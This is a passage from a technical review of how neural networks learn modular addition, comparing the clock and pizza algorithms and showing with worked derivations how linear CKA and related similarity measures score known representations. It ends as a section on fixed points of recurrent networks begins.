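where $J$ is a matrix of ones and the attention rate $\alpha$ runs from 0 (Model A) to 1 (Model B). (Yip and colleagues number the attention rate in the opposite direction.) In one set of experiments, they fixed the width at 128 numbers per position and chose $\alpha$ at random. In another, they also varied the width from 32 to 512.

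Low attention rates mostly produced pizzas, and high rates mostly clocks. When Zhong and colleagues plotted attention rate against width, the boundary between the two was close to a straight line, with wider networks needing a higher rate to become clocks. They suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. They found similar patterns after changing the nonlinear function, giving the two inputs separate embeddings, or adding an equals sign to the input.

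The architecture does not fully determine the label. The boundary suggested that a very wide network might learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention, so Zhong and colleagues trained some with width 1,024. After several attempts, they got one that they classify as a pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent. The label can also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded.

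The statistics changed continuously across the boundary. This suggests that some networks are hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas, so a single label would misdescribe these networks.

### Networks outside both classes

These results cover only networks with circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues selected them with a third statistic, circularity, which measures how closely, on average, each of the first four principal components of the embeddings follows a single-frequency wave. They counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5 per cent. Models A and B both scored around 99.8 per cent.

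The pass rate was 34.31 per cent for networks with one layer, 9.95 per cent for two layers, 11.55 per cent for three and 6.08 per cent for four. Some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

A network that fails the threshold may still use the clock or pizza algorithm rather than a third one. If two circles are almost the same size, a principal component can mix their frequencies. A component split equally between two frequencies scores only 50 per cent, even though both circles are intact. So 34.31 per cent is the share of networks that this procedure can label, and the true share of clocks and pizzas could be higher.

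### Using the labels to test a similarity score

Each label depends on thresholds applied to continuous statistics, and the thresholds are inconsistent. Zhong and colleagues describe distance irrelevance from 0 to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and from 0.4 to 1 as typical of clocks, but they separated the two with a cut-off of 0.6, together with a gradient symmetricity of 98 per cent. A network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 is therefore in the typical clock range but on the pizza side of the cut-off. Testers should report both statistics for every network and check whether their conclusion about a similarity measure changes with the cut-off. Using only networks with extreme values would make the labels more reliable but also the two groups easier to separate.

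High distance irrelevance is stronger evidence against a pizza than for a clock. Sager and colleagues applied the 0.6 cut-off to networks trained with different learning rules, with $p=31$ and the two inputs placed side by side instead of added. Their main networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula explained at most 0.12 percentage points more of the variance in the logits, compared with 19 points for artificial pizza logits, so these networks were very unlikely to be pizzas. But the clock formula explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the logits of their standard network. Zhong and colleagues had found that simple networks with side-by-side inputs usually have high distance irrelevance but are less often circular. The logits of one circular example resembled a clock's but did not match them.

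The attention rate largely determines the label, so it is hard to vary the algorithm independently of the architecture. However, the wide network with ordinary attention was labelled a pizza, so training many seeds at that width and attention rate might produce both labels within one architecture. Each label should also include networks with different frequencies, because a clock using frequencies 3, 17 and 44 carries out the same steps as one using 5, 11 and 20 but arranges the inputs differently.

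## Checking the labels: do clock and pizza networks differ?

Giving a clock network and a pizza network a high similarity score is an error only if the two run different algorithms. Two overlapping groups of researchers dispute that they do. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe a more general algorithm that covers both kinds of network. In a second paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both also arrange their inputs in the same geometric shape.

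### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets one replace addition with a large modulus by several additions with smaller ones. The remainders after division by 6 and by 11 uniquely identify a number from 0 to 65, because 6 × 11 = 66 and 6 and 11 have no common divisor greater than 1. If a sum modulo 66 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 6 and 3 when divided by 11, it must be 14. Numbers that share a remainder, such as 2, 8, 14 and 20 for division by 6, form a coset.

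A neuron that responds to a wave of the right frequency can pick out a coset. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave $\cos(2\pi\cdot 11a/66)$ equals $\cos(2\pi a/6)$, which depends only on the remainder when $a$ is divided by 6. But 59 is prime, so no frequency sorts the numbers from 0 to 58 into exact groups. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on the circle of a given frequency. On the circle with frequency 17, for example, 7 comes directly after 0, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. The table shows 14 and its four nearest neighbours on Model A's three main circles.

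| Frequency | Approximate coset around 14 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 |
| 3 | 33, 53, 14, 34, 54 |
| 44 | 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 |

Only 14 appears in all three rows. Neurons in a real network respond to much wider ranges and with varying strength, so the network adds up their contributions to each answer instead of intersecting sets.

The number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for modulus 59, five random frequencies have at least a 90 per cent chance of putting the correct answer's logit more than 0.5 above every other answer's, if each frequency contributes at most 1 to a logit. The frequency counts in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs closely followed logarithmic curves.

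The link to the original theorem is weaker. Networks trained with modulus 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that give approximate cosets, and one exact coset isn't enough to identify the answer.

The account is also very general. The proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets assumes only that they respond to waves, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sinusoidal function satisfies this assumption. An exact clock would qualify, since its logits are the same sum of cosines that McCracken and colleagues use to work out how many frequencies a network needs. So the account does not contradict the distinction between clocks and pizzas. They write that very different clock and pizza circuits can compute a network's features, and that networks can share an overall algorithm while their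 mechanisms vary.

### Simple neurons

A more specific claim concerns preactivations, the weighted sums that neurons compute before applying ReLU. McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its preactivation has the form

$$N(a,b)=\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R).$$

The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ excite the neuron most. The neuron's contribution to the logit for $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc+\phi_L+\phi_R)$. A simple neuron's preactivation is the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$. If attention had already added the angles, as Zhong and colleagues describe for the clock, the preactivation would instead be $\cos(w(a+b)+\phi)$.

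To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under many settings, then replaced neurons with fitted formulas and checked the accuracy. Simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough in every MLP layer and in the first transformer layer, but later transformer layers also needed waves in $a+b$. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) therefore describes both kinds of transformer as having pizza neurons in the first layer and clock interactions in later layers.

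### Equal phases give a disc, independent phases a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove a theorem about all the simple neurons in the first layer that share a frequency. If each neuron's two phases are equal, the whole group's preactivations depend on just two numbers:

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb).$$

This is the sum of the two embeddings, or twice the pizza algorithm's midpoint, and the 3,481 input pairs fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the preactivations depend on four numbers:

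$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb).$$

These points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one circle for $a$ and another for $b$. Adding the first number to the third and the second to the fourth maps the torus onto the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

The theorem rules out the clock's summed angles only because it assumes simple neurons, so the case against the clock depends on experiments showing that trained neurons are simple. Also, when the phases in a trained network are nearly equal, the preactivations formally depend on four numbers but lie very close to a disc.

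The phases also affect the output. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that a ReLU network of simple neurons with independent phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. To compare the two cases, we can average one neuron's contribution to the logit for $c$ over evenly spread phases:

$$\text{equal phases:}\quad \frac{2}{3\pi}\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c),$$
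$$\text{independent phases:}\quad \frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Apart from the constants, these are the pizza and clock logits. A network can therefore produce clock logits through ReLU and the spread of phases, without attention multiplying anything.

### Evidence from trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four designs. Two are the transformers with constant and learned attention. The other two, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat, have no attention. MLP-Add feeds the sum of the two embeddings into an MLP, while MLP-Concat feeds them in side by side.

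They first examined a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. For one frequency in each network, they collected the preactivations of all neurons with that frequency and computed their principal components. Two components explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the pizza network, the clock network and an MLP-Add network. In an MLP-Concat network, four components each explained about 25 per cent, as expected for a torus.

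In the released clock, the points formed a disc like the pizza's, with pairs of nearly opposite inputs close to the centre. An exact clock would put every pair at the same distance from the centre. The disc is better evidence against an exact clock than the 99 per cent figure, which an exact clock could also produce because a circle of summed angles lies in a plane.

To compare many networks, the researchers estimated neurons' phases. They trained networks from different random starting weights and recorded the input pair that produced each neuron's strongest response, since a simple neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when $a=b$. They call the distribution of these pairs a phase alignment distribution. In both kinds of transformer, the pairs clustered around the line $a=b$, though less tightly than in MLP-Add. In MLP-Concat, they were spread widely.

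This is evidence against most first-layer neurons being exact clock neurons. A neuron that responds only to $a+b$ activates equally for every pair with the same sum, so its recorded pair would often be far from the line $a=b$.

Maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.024 between the two kinds of transformer. Estimating the phases from the centre of each neuron's activity instead gave 0.018. The appendix lists 0.034 and 0.021 for the same comparisons, but in both sets of figures the transformers are much closer to each other than to MLP-Concat. The small differences between the transformers were still statistically significant, as expected with 20,000 neurons sampled per design.

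The number of networks is also unclear. The count is 703 networks across all four designs in the main text, but 703 of each design in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, since 703 is not divisible by four and the main text elsewhere mentions thousands of networks. The total would then be 2,812.

For networks with up to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollow spaces.

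| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Enclosed spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

They used persistent homology to estimate these counts from a finite set of points. This method links points that lie within a certain distance of each other and records which holes last as that distance increases. They trained 100 networks for each design and depth. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs, while MLP-Concat formed a torus. From the second layer on, MLP-Concat formed a circle, and the other designs formed either a disc or a circle. Transformers with learned attention formed fewer discs in later layers than those with constant attention.

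The method also classified some representations of the logits as discs. The ones the researchers checked by hand were rings with a central hole too small for the method to detect. Betti numbers are also a coarse test, because any solid blob has the same Betti numbers as a disc, whatever order the inputs are in.

### What remains of the older statistics

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the two statistics that Zhong and colleagues had used to label networks. For gradient symmetricity, they used all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers instead of 100 random ones. MLP-Add and MLP-Concat were near opposite extremes on both statistics, and the transformers were between them. The table gives the discrepancies between designs.

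| Designs compared | Phases | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| MLP-Concat and learned attention | 0.172 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

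The researchers conclude that the two kinds of transformer are very close on every measure. That is a fair description of their phases, but not of their gradient symmetricity, where the discrepancy is 0.78 and the researchers classify the difference as very strong in their own table. Gradient symmetricity distinguishes the two groups fairly well, and distance irrelevance does so more weakly. Neither statistic identifies the type of attention every time, because some networks overlap.

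They also infer from the large values in the second and third rows that the transformers do not perform vector addition, which seems to conflict with their claim that the transformers learn the vector-addition disc. The inference is weak because the discrepancy depends on how much two distributions overlap, not only on how far apart they are. If nearly all MLP-Add networks scored 1.00 and nearly all constant-attention networks scored 0.98, the discrepancy would be large even though the networks were almost the same.

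The remaining difference in gradients may arise because learned attention weights change with the inputs, so a small change to one embedding can have a different effect from the same change to the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe this attention as a weak nonlinearity. In the learned-attention networks, some first-layer neurons combined the simple form with a wave in $a+b$, the kind of term the clock algorithm uses.

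### Weighing the two accounts

Part of the disagreement is about where the clock's multiplication happens. According to Zhong and colleagues, attention performs it. If so, the MLP would receive summed angles, and these should appear in the preactivations, which are a linear function of the MLP's input. The discs are strong evidence against this version of the clock. But Yip and colleagues describe the clock as an algorithm in which the MLP multiplies its inputs. The first-layer preactivations come before that step, so a disc or torus there would not show whether the multiplication happens. By this definition, an MLP-Concat network with independent phases is a reasonable example of a clock.

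The large comparison also groups networks by architecture rather than by label, and only the released clock in it came labeled as a clock. Zhong and colleagues had found that learned attention can produce pizzas, especially in wide networks, and the learned-attention networks in the newer study covered a wide range on both statistics. If many of them were pizzas by the old criteria, their phases would resemble those of constant-attention networks whether or not true clocks exist. A more direct test would examine the phases of only the learned-attention networks with clear clock statistics.

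That network is still hard for the original account to explain, but the disc cannot be the whole explanation either. Model B, the clock that Zhong and colleagues analysed, has a distance irrelevance of 0.85, so $a-b$ accounts for at most 28 per cent of the variance in its correct logits. When they isolated a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. This would be very hard to achieve with a disc alone, because a disc shares the pizza algorithm's weakness on nearly opposite pairs.

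If the released clock behaves like Model B, the remaining 1 per cent or less of the variance may carry information that the network needs. In the networks studied by Lampinen and colleagues, a small share of the variance could hold a feature that mattered for the task. The waves in $a+b$ are a plausible source of that information, though neither paper tests this. One could keep only the disc in the preactivations and see whether accuracy falls for nearly opposite pairs.

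The argument from linear projection also has limits, because projecting the torus onto the disc loses information that no linear map can restore. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all the designs approximate a single torus-to-circle map, but through different intermediate shapes. The map adds two angles, taking the torus point with angles $wa$ and $wb$ to the circle point with angle $w(a+b)$. Any network that starts with circular embeddings and adds correctly has to approximate this map in some way, so sharing the map is close to computing the same function. If an algorithm is a sequence of steps, different intermediate shapes are a reason to call the algorithms different.

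Later papers use both descriptions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still attributes the clock algorithm to the standard transformer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the clock and pizza as separate solutions, and also cites the approximate Chinese Remainder account that unifies them. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the torus-to-circle map to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network give wrong answers. The successful changes were concentrated in the frequencies the network used, and they transferred between networks that shared frequencies. These results are evidence that the frequencies matter, but the clock and pizza formulas would lead to the same predictions.

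### Which pairs a tester can call different

The label for a pair of networks depends on the description the tester adopts.

| Basis for the label | Clock and pizza | MLP-Add and MLP-Concat |
|---|---|---|
| How logits depend on $a-b$ | Different | Different |
| Shape of first-layer preactivations | Same | Different |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | Same | Same |

A high similarity score between a clock network and a pizza network is therefore a separating error in the first row and a correct result in the others. Testers can still use these pairs, but should report them separately and state which label they assume. It would be circular to relabel the two networks as the same just because their preactivations look alike.

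MLP-Add and MLP-Concat make a safer pair because the older statistics and the newer geometry both separate them. But their architectures also differ, and a similarity score might reflect the architecture instead of the algorithm. A tester could avoid this by setting the weights by hand. An MLP that takes its inputs side by side can have either equal or independent phases, so both versions could be built with the same width and frequencies. The equal-phase version would produce a disc and pizza logits, while the independent-phase version would produce a torus and clock logits. Testing intermediate phases would show whether a score changes gradually or only once the difference is large.

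Under the Chinese Remainder account, even these two versions run the same algorithm, so comparing them would test whether a similarity measure groups networks that share an algorithm. A tester who accepts that account has to look outside this family for different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues found networks with non-circular embeddings that are candidates, but nobody has yet worked out how those networks add.

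## What linear CKA returns for known modular-addition representations

Two clock networks with different frequencies run the same algorithm under every description in the previous section. The idealised circles, discs and tori have exact formulas, so we can calculate whether linear CKA is high for such a pair, and what it is for a clock and a pizza or a disc and a torus. We derive the values in the next three subsections from these formulas rather than measuring them on trained networks.

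### Same algorithm, different frequencies

The clock's output is the angle-sum circle, whose matrix $X$ has columns $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$. Over all $n=p^2$ input pairs, each column averages 0, its square averages ½, and the product of the two columns averages 0. So $X^\top X/n=\tfrac12 I_2$, where $I_2$ is the 2-by-2 identity matrix.

Let $Y$ be the angle-sum circle of a second clock with a different frequency. The product of two waves with different frequencies also averages 0, so every entry of $Y^\top X$ is 0. CKA is therefore 0, the lowest possible score, even though the two networks carry out the same steps. The only exception is a pair of frequencies $f$ and $p-f$, which trace the same circle in opposite directions, so there are 29 distinct frequencies for $p=59$.

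Networks usually have several circles. If the columns for frequency $f$ have variance $\lambda_f$ in one network and $\mu_f$ in the other, the different frequencies contribute separately:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_f\lambda_f\mu_f}{\sqrt{\sum_f\lambda_f^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_f\mu_f^2}}.$$

The same formula holds for two sets of discs or two sets of tori. If two networks each have $K$ equally strong frequencies and share $m$ of them, their CKA is $m/K$. A clock with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 scores 0.67 against one with 3, 17 and 20, and 0 against one with 5, 11 and 20.

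If each network picked three of the 29 frequencies at random, the average score would be 3/29, or about 0.10, and 71 per cent of pairs would score exactly 0. Random choice is a reasonable first approximation. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), the dominant frequencies of neurons from 15 training runs were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports that the five strongest frequencies varied across six transformers trained with $p=113$ from different seeds. Random sets of five from the 56 available frequencies would give an average CKA of 0.09.

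Differences in frequency can also look like differences between architectures. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that two MLPs shared two of their five strongest frequencies, while a transformer had an entirely different set. If all five were equally strong, linear CKA would be 0.4 between the MLPs and 0 between either MLP and the transformer. A reader might infer from these scores that the transformer ran a different algorithm, although chance could explain them.

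Width can have a similar effect. A 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained with $p=23$ covered all 11 available frequencies. Two such networks have $m=K$, so they would score close to 1 if their frequencies were about equally strong. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider image classifiers learn more similar representations. In modular addition, wider networks could score as more similar because they cover more of the frequencies, without any change in the algorithm.

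### Clock against pizza, disc against torus

The pizza algorithm's output is the angle-sum circle multiplied by $r=|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. Because $p$ is odd, every combination of $a+b$ and $a-b$ modulo $p$ occurs exactly once, so $r$ is independent of the angle $w(a+b)$. If $X$ is the clock's output and $Y$ the pizza's at the same frequency, then

$$\tfrac1n X^\top X=\tfrac12 I_2,\qquad \tfrac1n Y^\top Y=\tfrac12\,\overline{r^2}\,I_2,\qquad \tfrac1n Y^\top X=\tfrac12\,\bar r\,I_2,$$

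where a bar stands for the average over all inputs. The average of $r$ is very close to $2/\pi$ and the average of $r^2$ is ½, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\bar r^{\,2}}{\overline{r^2}}\approx\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\approx 0.81.$$

The CKA of 0.81 equals the share of variance that the clock and pizza formulas explain in each other's logits. Comparing the logits also gives a CKA of 0.81, because the logits combine the two output columns at angles spaced evenly around the circle.

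For the disc, let $X$ have the columns $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. For the torus, let $Y$ have the four columns $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$. Then

$$\tfrac1n X^\top X=I_2,\qquad \tfrac1n Y^\top Y=\tfrac12 I_4,\qquad \tfrac1n X^\top Y=\tfrac12\,(I_2\;\;I_2).$$

The first two matrices have norms $\sqrt2$ and 1. The third has four entries of ½, so its squared norm is 1, and CKA is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$.

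The disc and the torus both score 0 against the angle-sum circle at the same frequency. They contain only waves in $a$ alone or $b$ alone, and the product of such a wave with one in $a+b$ averages 0.

The table compares these values with CCA and the normalised squared Procrustes distance, whose maximum is 2.

| Representations, over all input pairs | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Mean CCA correlation |
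|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, no shared frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Same shape, $m$ of $K$ frequencies shared | $m/K$ | $2(1-m/K)$ | $m/K$ |
| Clock output and pizza output, same frequency | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Disc and torus, same frequency | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Disc or torus and angle-sum circle, same frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 |

CKA therefore scores a clock and a pizza on the same circles higher (0.81) than two clocks that share two of three frequencies (0.67). The 0.81 is too high only if clocks and pizzas count as different algorithms, but the scores of 0.67 and 0 for pairs of clocks are grouping errors in either case.

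CCA ignores more differences than linear CKA, but it also returns 0 here, because no linear map turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. The distance that Sun and Toneva used for Congruity has the same problem. When two representations are uncorrelated, the best map from one to the other sends everything to zero, which leaves the largest possible error. CCA also gives the disc and torus a perfect score, although the disc is only a projection of the torus.

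Betti numbers are the same for every frequency, so they would group all the discs correctly, but they are too coarse to replace CKA.

### Other inputs and other layers

These values are computed over all $p^2$ pairs. Using a random sample of pairs changes them little, but using a structured subset can change them completely. With 100 random pairs, two angle-sum circles of different frequencies would score about 0.02 instead of 0.

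| Representations | All pairs | Only pairs with $a=b$ | All $a$, with $b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc and torus, same frequency | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Disc or torus and angle-sum circle, same frequency | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock output and pizza output, same frequency | 0.81 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Two angle-sum circles, different frequencies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $b$ is always 0, the columns that depend only on $b$ are constant, and centring removes them. The disc, torus and angle-sum circle then all become the same circle in $a$, so CKA cannot distinguish a network that has added its inputs from one that has only stored them. When $a=b$, the pizza's factor $r$ is always 1, so its output is identical to the clock's. Input pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle distinguish clocks from pizzas best.

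The disc and torus describe preactivations. After ReLU, for a very wide layer with evenly spread phases, CKA between the equal-phase and independent-phase versions is again 0.71, because the waves in $a$ alone and $b$ alone still account for most of the score. ReLU also adds waves at multiples of the original frequency, so two layers with different frequencies can overlap slightly, with a CKA of about 0.03 if one frequency is double the other.

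Two layers of the same network can also look unrelated. In a clock with independent phases, the MLP's input is a torus and its output is an angle-sum circle, so comparing the two gives a CKA of 0. If a tester mistakenly compares different stages of two networks, a score of 0 is not evidence that their algorithms differ.

The frequency problem remains when we compare logits. Two clocks with no shared frequencies have uncorrelated logits and a CKA of 0, although both give the highest logit to the correct answer for every sum. If we replace the logits with one-hot vectors of the final answers, CKA rises to 1, but it is then 1 for any two accurate networks, whatever their algorithms.

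### Measurements on trained networks

Few studies have published linear CKA scores for trained modular-addition networks. Sager and colleagues computed them for the first hidden layer of MLPs trained with $p=31$. They trained some networks normally. In others, they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in that layer received an equally large learning signal, which spread the computation over more neurons. Their other checks indicated that all the networks used the same Fourier-based algorithm.

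CKA averaged 0.57 between ordinary networks with different seeds, 0.74 between equalised networks, and 0.69 between an ordinary and an equalised network. A tester who grouped the networks by training method would conclude that ordinary networks resembled equalised ones more than they resembled each other.

Frequency overlap may explain these CKA values. With $p=31$, there are 15 distinct frequencies. The ordinary networks reached 97 per cent accuracy with just their 8 strongest frequencies, while the equalised networks needed 12 to reach 96 per cent. If each network used a random set of frequencies at equal strength, the expected CKA would be $8/15\approx0.53$ for two ordinary networks, $12/15=0.80$ for two equalised ones, and $\sqrt{8\times12}/15\approx0.65$ for one of each. These estimates are in the same order as the measured values and within 0.06 of each. The agreement could be partly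 luck, since the frequencies in real networks are not equally strong.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 15 MLPs with $p=97$ and neurons that square their inputs. Each network spread 99 per cent of its first-layer Fourier power over about 45 of the 48 available frequencies, but the strongest frequencies were almost entirely different from seed to seed. By the formula with $\lambda_f$ and $\mu_f$, this mismatch should lower CKA, because the formula multiplies variances and the strongest frequencies therefore dominate the score. Ding and colleagues found the same dependence on the largest components in a language model.

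The researchers also fitted a rotation from one network's hidden activations to another's, then passed the rotated activations through the second network's output layer. The answers were right 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent without the rotation. Networks trained on random labels or on multiplication scored 0.6 to 1.4 per cent after the same procedure. So the modular-addition networks shared enough information to do the task, even though their strongest frequencies differed.

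Procrustes distance still does not solve the frequency problem, since a rotation cannot convert one frequency into another. The test probably worked because almost every frequency was present in every network. It also measured accuracy, which can be high even if much of the variance remains unmatched. Neither study compared a clock network with a pizza network.

### Networks that copy different features

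CKA can be low even when two networks use exactly the same features. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove this with two networks that compute the same two uncorrelated features. The first network has $k$ copies of feature 1 and one copy of feature 2, and the second has one copy of feature 1 and $k$ copies of feature 2. Each network divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so the next layer receives the same signals in both.

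The copies give the features weights of $(k,1)$ in one network and $(1,k)$ in the other, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{k\cdot1+1\cdot k}{\sqrt{k^2+1}\,\sqrt{1+k^2}}=\frac{2k}{k^2+1}.$$

With $k=10$, linear CKA is 20/101, or about 0.20, and it approaches 0 as $k$ grows. CCA would return 1, because an invertible linear map converts either representation into the other. Scaling up a ReLU neuron and scaling down its outgoing weights has the same effect as copying it.

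The calculation also applies to frequencies. Two clocks that both use frequencies 3 and 17 also score 0.20 if the first gives frequency 3 ten times the variance of frequency 17 and the second does the reverse. Trained networks do not always represent frequencies equally. In the networks with modulus 66 in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, frequencies 22 and 33 had substantially fewer neurons than the others.

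Yamins and Nayebi propose two corrected versions of CKA. Axis-quotiented CKA merges neurons that are copies or rescaled versions of each other, removes other redundant neurons, scales the remaining features to the same length, and weights them equally. In the example above, this raises the score to 1. Balanced CKA also removes redundancy, but gives more weight to features whose outgoing connections are strong relative to the resources needed to produce them, so it keeps some information about how much the network relies on each feature.

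They prove that axis-quotiented CKA is 1 if an exact linear map relates the two networks at two adjacent layers, provided that no neurons are redundant and some other technical conditions hold. They also prove that CKA close to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes fit after rescaling. They conclude that a low uncorrected CKA is weak evidence by itself.

These corrections do not help when two clocks share no frequencies, because the clocks then have different features rather than different numbers of copies, and no linear map relates them. The corrections also help only partly when some frequencies have more neurons than others. Two neurons with the same frequency but different phases are not copies, so each still counts separately, and a frequency with 200 such neurons still outweighs one with 20.

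### Matching the frequencies before comparing

A more direct remedy uses what researchers know about modular addition to compare neurons one frequency group at a time, which prevents the strongest frequencies from dominating the score. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped neurons by frequency before examining their geometry. They recorded each neuron's preactivation on every pair $(a,b)$ and used a Fourier transform to find its main frequency.

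The groups still need a common frequency, so the researchers relabelled the inputs. For a group with frequency $f$, they replaced $(a,b)$ with $(da,db)$ modulo $p$, where $d$ is the number for which $df$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. With $p=59$, $d$ is 7 for frequency 17 and 45 for frequency 21, and both frequencies become 1.

The groups that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined in the released pizza and clock networks have those frequencies, and both are close to discs. If they were perfect discs, their CKA would be 0 before relabelling and 1 afterwards. Once frequencies match, other idealised groups with the same shape also score 1, while a disc and a torus score 0.71 and the clock and pizza outputs score 0.81. A threshold of 0.9 would then separate the different shapes and output rules without splitting any matching pair, though imperfect shapes would bring the scores of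 matching and non-matching pairs closer together.

This procedure discards information about how many frequencies a network uses and how it combines them. It also requires each neuron to have one clear frequency, but in the ordinary networks that Sager and colleagues trained, the strongest frequency accounted for only 67 per cent of a neuron's input-weight Fourier power on average.

We can also apply one relabeling of the inputs to the whole network. For example, multiplying the inputs by 41 turns frequencies 3, 17 and 44 into 5, 11 and 25, if we count a frequency and its negative as the same. Two of these match a clock with frequencies 5, 11 and 20, so the score against that clock rises from 0 to 0.67. No single multiplication makes all three match.

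A tester could try all 29 distinct multiplications for $p=59$ and keep the highest score. This requires knowing the task but not the mechanism, because multiplying both inputs by $d$ also multiplies their sum by $d$. But the search also raises scores between networks that use different algorithms. Some multiplication always matches at least one of their frequencies, so a clock and a pizza with three equally strong frequencies each would score at least 0.27 at the output.

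Grouping neurons and relabelling each group requires more knowledge, because the tester must already know that the networks represent numbers as waves and know each neuron's frequency. For most trained networks, nobody knows which features to group or which relabelling of the inputs would make those features match.

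## Recurrent networks with known fixed points: grouping networks that share a mechanism

Recurrent networks partly avoid this problem because researchers can often work out how such a network stores information by studying how its state changes over time, without knowing what any neuron represents. When networks of different designs share a mechanism, researchers can test whether a similarity measure groups them together.

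### Reading a mechanism from fixed points

A fixed point of a recurrent network is a state $h$ that stays the same from one step to the next while the input $u$ is constant, so $F(h,u)=h$, where $F$ gives the network's next state. A stable fixed point can store a memory, because the state returns to it after a small disturbance. At an unstable fixed point, some disturbances grow. A saddle is an unstable fixed point where disturbances in some directions still shrink.

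Running a network until it stops moving finds only the stable points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, instead searched for states where the speed is zero. For a network that updates in steps, this means minimising

$$q(h)=\tfrac12\lVert F(h,u)-h\rVert^2.$$

They started the search from many states that the network visits while performing its task, then linearised the network around each fixed point $h^*$:

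$$F(h^*+\delta,u)\approx h^*+J\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small displacement and $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at $h^*$. The eigenvalues of $J$ show how displacements grow or shrink at each step. A direction is unstable if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size.

A network with one neuron, whose next state is $x'=\tanh(2x)$, has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.96. The slope of $\tanh(2x)$ is 2 at 0, so a small displacement from 0 doubles at each step. At ±0.96 the slope is 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. A state that starts at 0.01 moves to 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and so on, and reaches 0.96 after ten steps. A search that minimises speed, meaning how far the state moves in one step, can end at 0 instead. Between 0 and 0.96, speed is highest at about 0.44, so a search that starts between 0 and 0.44 ends at 0, even though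 the network's own state moves away from 0.

If we add an input, so that $x'=\tanh(2x+u)$, the neuron becomes a one-bit memory. A single pulse of $u=3$ takes the state from −0.96 to about 0.8, after which it settles at 0.96. A pulse weaker than about 1.9 leaves the state below 0, from which it returns to −0.96. The unstable point at 0 is the boundary between the two stored states.

### The three-bit flip-flop

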